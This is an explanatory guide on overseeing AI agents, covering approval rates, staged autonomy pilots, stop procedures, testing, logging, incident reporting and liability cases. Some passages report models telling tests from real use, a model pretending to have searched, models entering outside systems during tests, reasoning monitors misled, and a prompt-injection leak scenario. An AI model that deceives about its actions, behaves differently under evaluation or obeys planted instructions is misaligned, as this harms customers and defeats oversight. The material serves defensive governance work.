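Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so they may have cared less than an engineer would. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% is far too low for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

Data from real use show similar habits. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of the requests are probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic's earlier study of agent use found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*.

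Specialists can also rely too much on a computer's advice, which is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. One group received correct recommendations, and the other received errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%. The trial was small, and real systems are rarely wrong half the time, but the errors lowered the physicians' scores even though they were free to ignore the advice.

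Adding a human reviewer behind an automated check may achieve less than managers expect. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check, called auto mode, missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the software's. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

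### Approving each action or supervising the whole

The main reason to have a person approve each action is that no other form of human oversight can prevent a particular mistake before it happens. An alarm would have come too late for PocketOS. Individual approval also shows who allowed the action, and it suits new agents whose weaknesses nobody knows yet.

The alternative, which uses people's attention more efficiently, is to set limits, let the agent work within them, check a random sample and respond to alarms. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's 2,000 daily actions are wrong, and a clerk spends the five hours checking 100 actions chosen at random. The clerk has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one error on the first day, and about a 92% chance within five days. By then the agent will have made about 50 errors, so the method is acceptable only if each error is small or reversible.

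Experienced users seem to be moving towards this kind of supervision. They approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the users could explain part of the gap.

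Automated checks also have limits. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial cases, the check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The evidence supports supervising most actions by setting limits and reviewing samples, and requiring individual approval only for the few that are both serious and hard to undo. A clerk who sees ten important requests a day has time to read them. The organisation can check whether the clerk reads them by occasionally inserting a harmless test request with an obvious error, as Anthropic did. If the clerk approves most of these, the approval step gives little protection.

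### Utah's prescribing pilot

An organisation can also start with approval of every action and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing such staged autonomy with Nolla Health, a company whose AI has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne since 5 October 2026. The state can suspend some of its rules for a limited trial. The company's plan has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

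| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Until the pilot ends |

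Reports differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. In some reports, the second stage ends at the 500th patient overall, while in others it covers 500 patients in addition to those in the first stage.

Nolla's AI can choose only from preapproved acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company use the exemption only for the services in its proposal and bars it from excluding liability for harm in its terms of service. Nolla must also report to the state monthly, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

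To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These conditions are far better than a fixed date, but 100 patients provide limited evidence. If no serious event occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%.

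The agreement rate also depends on how the organisation measures it. Another company, Doctronic, has used AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah since January. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals, and the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. Only the second figure would meet a 95% target. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may also agree out of habit. Their agreement would be more convincing if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

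Doctronic's progress has been slow. Its AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers Doctronic's staged reviews and other safeguards meaningful, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But in March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's head said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah involved board members in developing the Nolla pilot.

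### What should permit each stage

The shop could use the same method for its refund agent. Before letting the agent pay without approval, it should have clerks judge several hundred claims independently and compare their decisions with the agent's. The claims must include enough false ones, because if 98% are valid, an agent that pays every claim would agree with the clerks 98% of the time. The shop should also check groups such as claims in Portuguese separately, and set the pass mark before it sees the results.

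Before moving from full review to samples, the shop needs evidence that its error rate has stayed stable, that its alarms work, and that staff usually find mistakes while they can still correct them. It also needs a large enough sample. If a serious error occurs twice in a month, a 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the cases. Finding rare errors therefore requires alarms and complaints as well as samples, which is why Nolla's plan to review every reported side effect is important.

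The shop should write down what would send the agent back a stage, such as a serious error, a new model or a fall in agreement. Without such a rule, managers who have already reassigned the reviewers will be reluctant to bring them back.

### A stop procedure that works

Every stage needs a way to stop the agent that works even if the agent does not follow a typed instruction to stop. The duty manager should be able to disable the agent's credentials in the payment system, even if the agent's control panel has failed.

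Disabling an account may not be enough to stop an agent. Some access keys keep working until they expire, which is another reason to make them short-lived. The shop must also cancel payments and emails that are waiting in a queue, and turn off schedules or incoming messages that could restart the agent. If the agent has passed work to other agents, someone has to stop those agents too.

The sooner a faulty agent is stopped, the less money the organisation loses. In the example of the mistyped returns period, the refund agent paid out €2,400 an hour and lost the shop €36,000 overnight. If an alarm had reached the duty manager after an hour and the manager had stopped the agent 15 minutes later, the shop would have lost €3,000. Software can react faster than a manager. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.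 The shop could suspend refunds automatically when they exceed twice the usual hourly total.

The people on duty need permission to stop the agent without first finding its owner, and should not fear blame for a false alarm. They also need a way to keep serving customers, such as a simple claims form that clerks process by hand. The shop should rehearse this every few months, including at night, and time how long it takes to stop all payments. The agent should restart only after someone has found the cause and the owner has then approved the restart.

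## Testing, record-keeping and incident reporting

The shop can rely on its caps, approval steps and stop procedure only if it has tested them. It also needs records of what the agent did and a plan for reporting incidents to the authorities.

### Testing whole tasks

Testers can grade a model on the text it returns, but to test an agent they have to check what happened in the systems it uses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where the tester has to check whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The test therefore has to cover the model, the scaffolding and the tools together.

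The shop could test the claim for the cracked kettle like this:

1. Build a copy of the order database, payment system and mailbox, with invented customers and the same instructions and limits as the live agent. No real money moves.
2. Reset the copy before each run. Leftover data can distort results: Anthropic found that Claude did better on some internal tests because it had examined the history of earlier attempts.
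3. Run the whole claim several times, from the customer's first message to the closing email.
4. Compare the copy before and after each run. There should be one refund of €64 to the original card, the expected emails, one note and no other change.
5. Repeat the claim with faults and attacks, such as a payment system that times out after paying, a message in Portuguese, or a photograph that contains planted instructions.

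The fourth step catches side effects. An agent might refund the right amount but also overwrite another customer's address, and a test that checked only the refund would miss the error. Ordinary software can make this comparison. A second model can grade the tone of the emails, as long as people regularly check its grades against their own.

The tests need false claims as well as valid ones. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures. The tests can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on one set of research tasks, then 95% after staff corrected the grading and tasks and used less restrictive scaffolding. Someone should therefore read the records of failed runs before attributing the failures to the agent.

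An average success rate leaves out much of what a deployer needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured four other properties in 15 models: whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The paper leaves harm out of its overall score because an agent that caused catastrophic harm 1% of the time and was otherwise safe would still have a good average.

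*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing begins, and counting prohibited actions that an agent attempted but a control blocked. If a shop's payment system blocks an agent's refund to a stranger's card, the control has worked, but the shop should still find out why the agent attempted it.

### How many runs are enough

A single run of each task can mislead, because an agent's results on individual tasks can vary widely even when its overall score is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding model five times on each of 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet the standard deviation of its overall score across runs was less than one point out of 100.

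Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36.

The limit of about 3/n used for Utah's patients also applies to test runs. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. At 10,000 requests a month, a 1% rate would mean about 100 failures a month. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

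It matters whether the test runs are independent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats testing as sampling at two levels, first tasks and then attempts at each task. If the shop's 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 claims, it has sampled only 30 claims. Suppose the agent always fails on split deliveries, which make up 5% of real claims, and on nothing else. There is about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of the 30 claims involves a split delivery, in which case the agent would get a perfect score. With 300 different claims, that chance is practically zero.

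The shop should therefore use most of its test runs on different claims, and repeat the claims where inconsistency would do the most harm. An event that happens once in 100,000 claims probably won't appear even in 3,000 runs, so the shop still needs the caps.

### Why test results may not carry over

A test result, like an approval, applies only to the version tested, so the shop should rerun the full set of tests after each change. It should also rerun a smaller set every week, in case the supplier has changed something without notice.

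Models can also often tell a test from real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The shop's test claims should therefore look like real ones, with spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and plausible order numbers.

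Many models can tell records of tests from records of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a mixture of the two. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed: one study found that models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on their results, while another found that such reasoning reduced covert misbehaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers began each prompt by saying that it was a test, which almost eliminated a bias they had measured in Claude Opus 4.7. A deployer therefore can't assume that recognising a test has no effect on its own agent.

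One way to make tests harder for a model to recognise is to replay real work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed the final reply and had a new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified these replays as tests about as rarely as it did real traffic. The researchers used the replays to forecast how often misbehaviour would occur, and the forecasts were usually, but not always, close enough to be useful. They predicted that one kind of misbehaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

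The shop could replay last month's claims in the same way before it accepts a new model, using recorded answers in place of the payment system. It would need a lawful basis for reusing customers' messages, and the recordings would not help once the new agent made a request that the old one had not.

### What the action log should contain

The log should come from the software between the agent and its tools. If the model wrote it, the log could contain the same false reports as the model's other output. It should sit in a separate account where the agent cannot alter it. For the kettle refund, one entry might look like this:

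| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, in one time zone for all systems | 14:06:31 UTC, 3 November 2026 |
| Claim, run and step | Claim 58213, run 1, step 3 |
| Agent account and credential used | refund-agent-01; one-time payment key |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Model 5.2; instructions 31; tools 12 |
| Who or what started the run | Customer's email, message 7741 |
| What the agent had read | Order 90417; message 7741; photograph 2206 |
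| Exact tool call | Refund €64 on order 90417 |
| Checks and their results | Under €200: passed. Original card: passed |
| Approval | None required. Otherwise: who approved, when, and what they saw |
| Tool's response | Paid, confirmation number 33018 |
| Policy rule applied | Rule 4, damaged on arrival |
| Model's stated reason | "Photograph shows a crack" (model's text, unverified) |
| Notices sent | AI notice, version 3 |
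| Later events | None. Otherwise: complaint, reversal or correction |

The British regulators in the DRCF cite an agent's refusal of a refund as an example of a decision that people may find hard to contest. Suppose a customer complains that an agent refused to refund a €40 lamp. The log shows that the agent counted the 30-day limit from the delivery of the order's first parcel, but the lamp arrived in the second. A clerk can correct this in minutes. If the log recorded only "refused, too late", the clerk might repeat the mistake.

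A regulator might ask how many Quebec claims the agent settled on its own in October, and whether each customer received the notice that provincial law requires. The shop can search its records by province, approval and notice. It can then answer that the agent settled 790 claims on its own and that two customers received no notice, and write to those two customers.

If refunds suddenly increase one evening, an engineer can sort them by version and see that the increase began with version 32 of the instructions, which contained the mistyped returns period. The log also lists every customer who benefited. Without the version field, the engineer might have spent hours investigating the model.

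The model's stated reason is the least reliable field in the record. Anthropic learned this when it investigated incidents in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. It first reported, based on what the models had written in their reasoning, that they had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

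Anthropic then reran the models from points in the records, changing some of the evidence to see whether their actions changed too. An engineer can do the same with a disputed refund. If the agent says it paid because of a crack shown in the photograph, but still pays in 19 of 20 reruns without the photograph, the crack was probably not why it paid.

### Full logs and data minimisation

A complete log is also a large collection of personal data. It can hold customers' addresses, photographs of their homes and remarks about their health, and is an attractive target for thieves. Data protection law requires the shop both to account for its decisions and to keep no more personal data than it needs. The British regulators mention traceable logs and data minimisation together but do not explain how to reconcile them.

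Keeping two separate sets of records would help the shop considerably. The first holds the table above, with reference numbers in place of messages and photographs. The second holds the messages and photographs, with tighter access and earlier deletion. A digital fingerprint of each file, kept in the first set, can later show whether anyone has altered the file. The first set also needs a deletion date because it still contains personal data, since a claim number can be traced to a customer.

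If the shop deletes the photograph too early, nobody can check whether the kettle was cracked, so it should suspend deletion for any disputed claim. It should never store passwords, access keys or full card numbers in either place.

### Watching the live agent

Tests show what an agent did with chosen claims, while monitoring shows what it does with real ones. Monitoring also finds problems later, often after a customer has felt them. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the Canadian guidance on model risk, expects banks to monitor more often and more closely the riskier a model is. The shop might start with these signals and adjust the thresholds:

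| Signal | Who receives the alert | What happens immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly refunds exceed twice the usual total | Duty manager | Software stops all refunds |
| The agent opens more than five orders for one claim | Security team | Software stops that claim, and the agent after three such claims |
| The payment system blocks a refund to a different card | Security team | Software stops that claim |
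| Refusals rise sharply in one language or country | Owner | Clerks review those refusals |
| Clerks reverse more than 5% of sampled decisions | Owner | Clerks resume approving every claim |
| Log entries are missing, or the model version has changed | Duty manager and engineer | Software stops the agent |

Monitoring should also distinguish the agent's activity from that of staff, as Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) advises. This is easy if the agent has its own account.

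People will learn to ignore the alerts if too many are false. Suppose 10 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions are wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the correct ones. It would raise about 28 alerts a day, of which eight would be real. A clerk can review that many, but the monitor should not wake the duty manager for each one.

A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning should not be the only safeguard. Anthropic tested such monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The signals in the table are based on the model's actions instead.

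### Responding to an incident

The shop should decide in advance who leads the response and who may contact the authorities. The work then runs in this order:

1. Follow the rehearsed stop procedure.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, the agent's memory and the current versions of its instructions and tools, and suspend automatic deletion.
3. Write down when staff first noticed the problem and when they became reasonably sure of it, because different legal deadlines run from different moments.
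4. Establish what the agent did and whom it affected, and check the answer by a second method. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed an incident that it found later.
5. Limit the harm, for example by recovering payments, resetting passwords and removing planted text from memory.
6. Report to the authorities and tell the people affected. The first report can usually be incomplete.
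7. Correct the cause, add the case to the tests, and restart only with the owner's approval.

If an organisation repairs an agent after an incident without first making copies, it may destroy the only evidence of the cause. For a high-risk system, the repair may also be unlawful, because Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

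### How long to keep records

| Rule | Record | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Logs that the provider or deployer controls | At least 6 months |
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Provider's technical documentation | 10 years |
| GDPR | Personal data, including logs | No longer than necessary; no fixed number |
| DORA and NIS2 | Security logs | No single fixed period; the organisation sets one and justifies it |
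| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer's technical documentation | 10 years or the product's support period, whichever is longer |
| US consumer lending rules | Credit applications and decisions | 25 months after notice of the decision |
| US electronic payment rules | Evidence of compliance | 2 years |
| US securities rules for brokers | Trading and business records | Mostly 3 or 6 years, depending on the record |
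| PIPEDA | Record of every security breach | 24 months |
| Quebec's privacy act | Personal information used in a decision | At least 1 year after the decision |
| Quebec's privacy act | Register of confidentiality incidents | At least 5 years |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Retired models in the inventory | A period the bank considers reasonable |

The Quebec rule limits how early the shop can delete photographs. If it erased them all after 90 days, it would break the rule for any claim from Quebec that the agent had decided using a photograph. In Colorado, the employer should check the new AI law and the final rules for record-keeping duties before 1 January 2027.

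### Who must report, and when

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system to the national market surveillance authority | Awareness of a serious incident | Immediately once a link to the system is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
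| GDPR | Controller to the data protection authority | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
| DORA | Financial firm to its supervisor | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the second |
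| NIS2 | Covered organisation to the national cyber response team or authority | Awareness of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report a month after that notice |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Awareness of an actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident |
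| US banking rule | Bank to its main federal regulator | Determination that an incident has materially disrupted the bank, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours |
| US securities rule for listed companies | Company to investors, in a public filing | Determination that a cyber incident is material | 4 business days |
| US securities rule on customer data | Broker or investment adviser to affected customers | Awareness of likely unauthorised access | 30 days |
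| Colorado breach law | Organisation to residents, and to the attorney general if at least 500 are affected | Determination that a breach occurred | 30 days |
| PIPEDA | Organisation to the Privacy Commissioner and affected people | Determination that a breach creates a real risk of significant harm | As soon as feasible |
| Quebec's privacy act | Business to the provincial regulator and affected people | An incident that creates a risk of serious injury | Promptly |
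| OSFI's incident advisory | Bank or insurer to OSFI | An incident that meets OSFI's criteria | 24 hours |

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should begin for recruitment agents on 2 December 2027. A serious incident can be a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination against disabled applicants. Some providers must report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados.

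A deployer that finds a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. The law firm Freshfields notes that no answer within 24 hours counts as a failure to reach the provider, so the deployer needs an emergency contact there. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement came with draft guidance and a reporting template that organisations can use to prepare.

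The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting personal data breaches to the authority from 72 hours to 96, and requiring those reports only when the risk is high. Until that becomes law, the 72-hour deadline applies.

### One leak, hour by hour

Suppose the shop has not yet set an alert for unusual order look-ups. Over a weekend, instructions planted in a customer's message lead the refund agent to open other people's orders and email them to a stranger. The orders contain names, addresses and the answers to account security questions. The leak affects 2,600 customers: 1,300 in the EU, 700 in Colorado, 350 in Quebec and 250 in Ontario.

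| Hour | What happens | Who must report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 09:00) | A clerk notices hundreds of unusual emails. The duty manager disables the agent's keys | Nobody yet, because the shop does not know what the emails contain |
| 2 | The log shows that they contained customers' details | The shop's 72 hours under the GDPR begin. It must also assess the harm to its Canadian customers |
| 4 | The shop alerts its supplier, which finds the same attack on other customers' agents | If NIS2 covers the supplier and the incident is significant, the supplier's 24 hours begin |
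| 20 | Engineers finish the list of customers and find the security answers among the data | The shop should now report to Canada's Privacy Commissioner and Quebec's regulator. Colorado's 30 days begin |
| 24 | The shop resets the security answers and writes to all 2,600 customers | This can satisfy the duties to tell customers, if each letter contains what the local law requires |
| 28 | | The supplier's NIS2 warning is due |
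| 74 (Thursday, 11:00) | | The shop's GDPR report is due |
| 76 | | The supplier's fuller NIS2 notice is due |
| 740 (about day 31) | | The shop's notice to Colorado's attorney general is due, because at least 500 residents are affected |

The security answers matter in Colorado because its breach law covers only listed kinds of data. The list includes an email address together with answers that open an online account, but not a name and home address alone. The GDPR has no such list, so its reporting period began at hour 2. If the shop has its main EU office in Ireland, it can normally report to the Irish authority alone. Without an EU office, it would have to notify the authority in each member state where affected customers live.

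The AI Act requires no incident report here, because the refund agent is not high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act also does not apply if the agent runs only on the supplier's servers.

A bank with the same leak would have less time. If it became aware at hour 2 and classified the incident as major at hour 6, its first DORA report would be due at hour 10. OSFI would expect a report within a day. The American 36-hour rule might not apply, because it covers only incidents that disrupt the bank, and customers could still pay through the ordinary menu. But under separate federal guidance, a bank should tell its regulator as soon as possible when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.

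## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

People who lose money, data or a job because of an agent may be able to claim compensation for breach of contract, negligence, a defective product or discrimination. This applies whether or not the organisation has told them about a leak or a regulator has fined someone. They will usually claim against the organisation that used the agent, which may then try to recover the cost from its supplier or insurer.

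### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but Air Canada would not pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

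Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

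Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's summary of an argument the airline had barely explained, though news reports often attribute it to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, so Air Canada was responsible for its answers as for any other page, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

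The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The tribunal seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt C$10.

The decision does not bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether they could have protected the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) saw the ruling as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling would help a customer whom the refund agent had misinformed about the returns period. It is less useful when an agent deletes data or places an order, because Air Canada's chatbot only gave information.

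### Can an agent bind its owner to a contract?

In law, an "agent" is normally a person or company that acts for another. Software is neither, so American states made separate rules for it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound.

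Canada's Uniform Electronic Commerce Act, a model law that most provinces have followed, also lets electronic agents form contracts. In the EU, whether they can do so depends mainly on each country's contract law.

The drafters were thinking of ordering systems that follow fixed rules, but the American definition depends on the absence of human review, not on how the program works. An agent built on a language model therefore fits it easily.

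Suppose the online shop tells a purchasing agent to order 100 kettles at $20 each. The agent orders 1,000, and the American wholesaler's system confirms the order. The shop faces a bill for $20,000 instead of $2,000.

1. **Is there a contract?** Probably, for 1,000 kettles. The wholesaler received a clear order from the shop's account and could not see the instruction to buy 100.
2. **Can the shop use the special rule on electronic errors?** Probably not. The Act lets an individual cancel a mistake made while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, if the system gave no chance to correct it. The individual must also report the mistake promptly and not benefit from the goods. Canada's model law has a similar rule. It protects a person who types an extra zero, but here the shop's own software made the mistake.
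3. **Does the ordinary law of mistake help?** It may, if the wholesaler knew or should have known of the error. The shop has a good argument if it has ordered exactly 100 kettles every month for three years, and a poor one if its orders range from 50 to 2,000.
4. **What would the shop owe?** If it refuses 900 kettles and the wholesaler resells them for $17 each, the wholesaler can generally claim the difference of $3 per kettle, or $2,700, plus its costs. If it could have supplied the second buyer anyway, it may claim its lost profit on the 900 instead.

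The third step is difficult when software accepts the order and nobody at the wholesaler sees it. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it suits a language model less well because nobody chose in advance how the model would respond to each order. The ruling does not bind North American courts.

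The shop can avoid the dispute by setting a quantity limit on its own agent. It could also agree with the wholesaler that a person must confirm any order above 200 units. If the shop then followed this procedure and the wholesaler did not, the Act would let the shop cancel a mistaken order that the procedure would have caught.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

To win a negligence claim, a person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm. Whether an agent's owner took reasonable care depends largely on how it tested, limited and monitored the agent. A shop that rehearses its procedure for stopping the agent and keeps the results has evidence that it took care.

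American and Canadian courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The car rental firms that lost bookings after the PocketOS deletion would therefore probably have to rely on their contracts. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, which is why Moffatt could claim the difference in fares.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

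Other defences remain. If its coding agent deleted a customer's data, the software company could still argue that:

- something else caused the loss;
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen it;
- another party, such as the cloud host, was partly at fault;
- the customer sued too late or had agreed to limit the company's liability.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with the defence that the bill bars, and cited *Moffatt* as one failed attempt. Two business groups feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify that defendants could still raise other defences.

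The law probably changes few outcomes, because a company can still point to its agent's autonomy to argue that a loss was unforeseeable. For example, it might argue that nobody could have expected the agent to search for a key meant for another job. That argument became less plausible in April 2026, when the PocketOS case became public.

### Mobley v. Workday

A software supplier can also be sued by people its customers turned down. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday, a supplier of personnel software. Every application failed, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

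Federal discrimination statutes mainly bind employers, and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer. His lawyers argued that it was covered anyway, as an employment agency or as the employers' agent. The court rejected the first argument because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). It accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The statutes' definitions of "employer" include an employer's agents. "Agent" is used here in its legal sense and refers to Workday the company, not its software.

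The court preliminarily certified the age claim on 16 May 2025, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. This allows other applicants aged 40 and over to be notified of the case and join it. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the group could include millions of people and that the court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list.

Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the same, according to HR Dive, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. In its latest reported ruling, the court largely refused to dismiss Mobley's amended claims (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). The law firm Duane Morris describes that ruling as mainly procedural. No court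 has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

A claim against the supplier may not protect an employer that uses the recruitment agent. An applicant can sue both companies, and claimants can use the supplier's customer list to identify employers to add. The employer also has no general right under Title VII to make the supplier share an award. The Supreme Court refused an employer such a right against trade unions in 1981, so the employer would have to rely on its supply contract for any repayment, and courts may not enforce every repayment clause.

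### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

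The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a product's cybersecurity and its ability to learn after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later if an update, or the lack of a necessary security update, caused it.

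People rarely know why a software product failed, so the directive helps them to prove it. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
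- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

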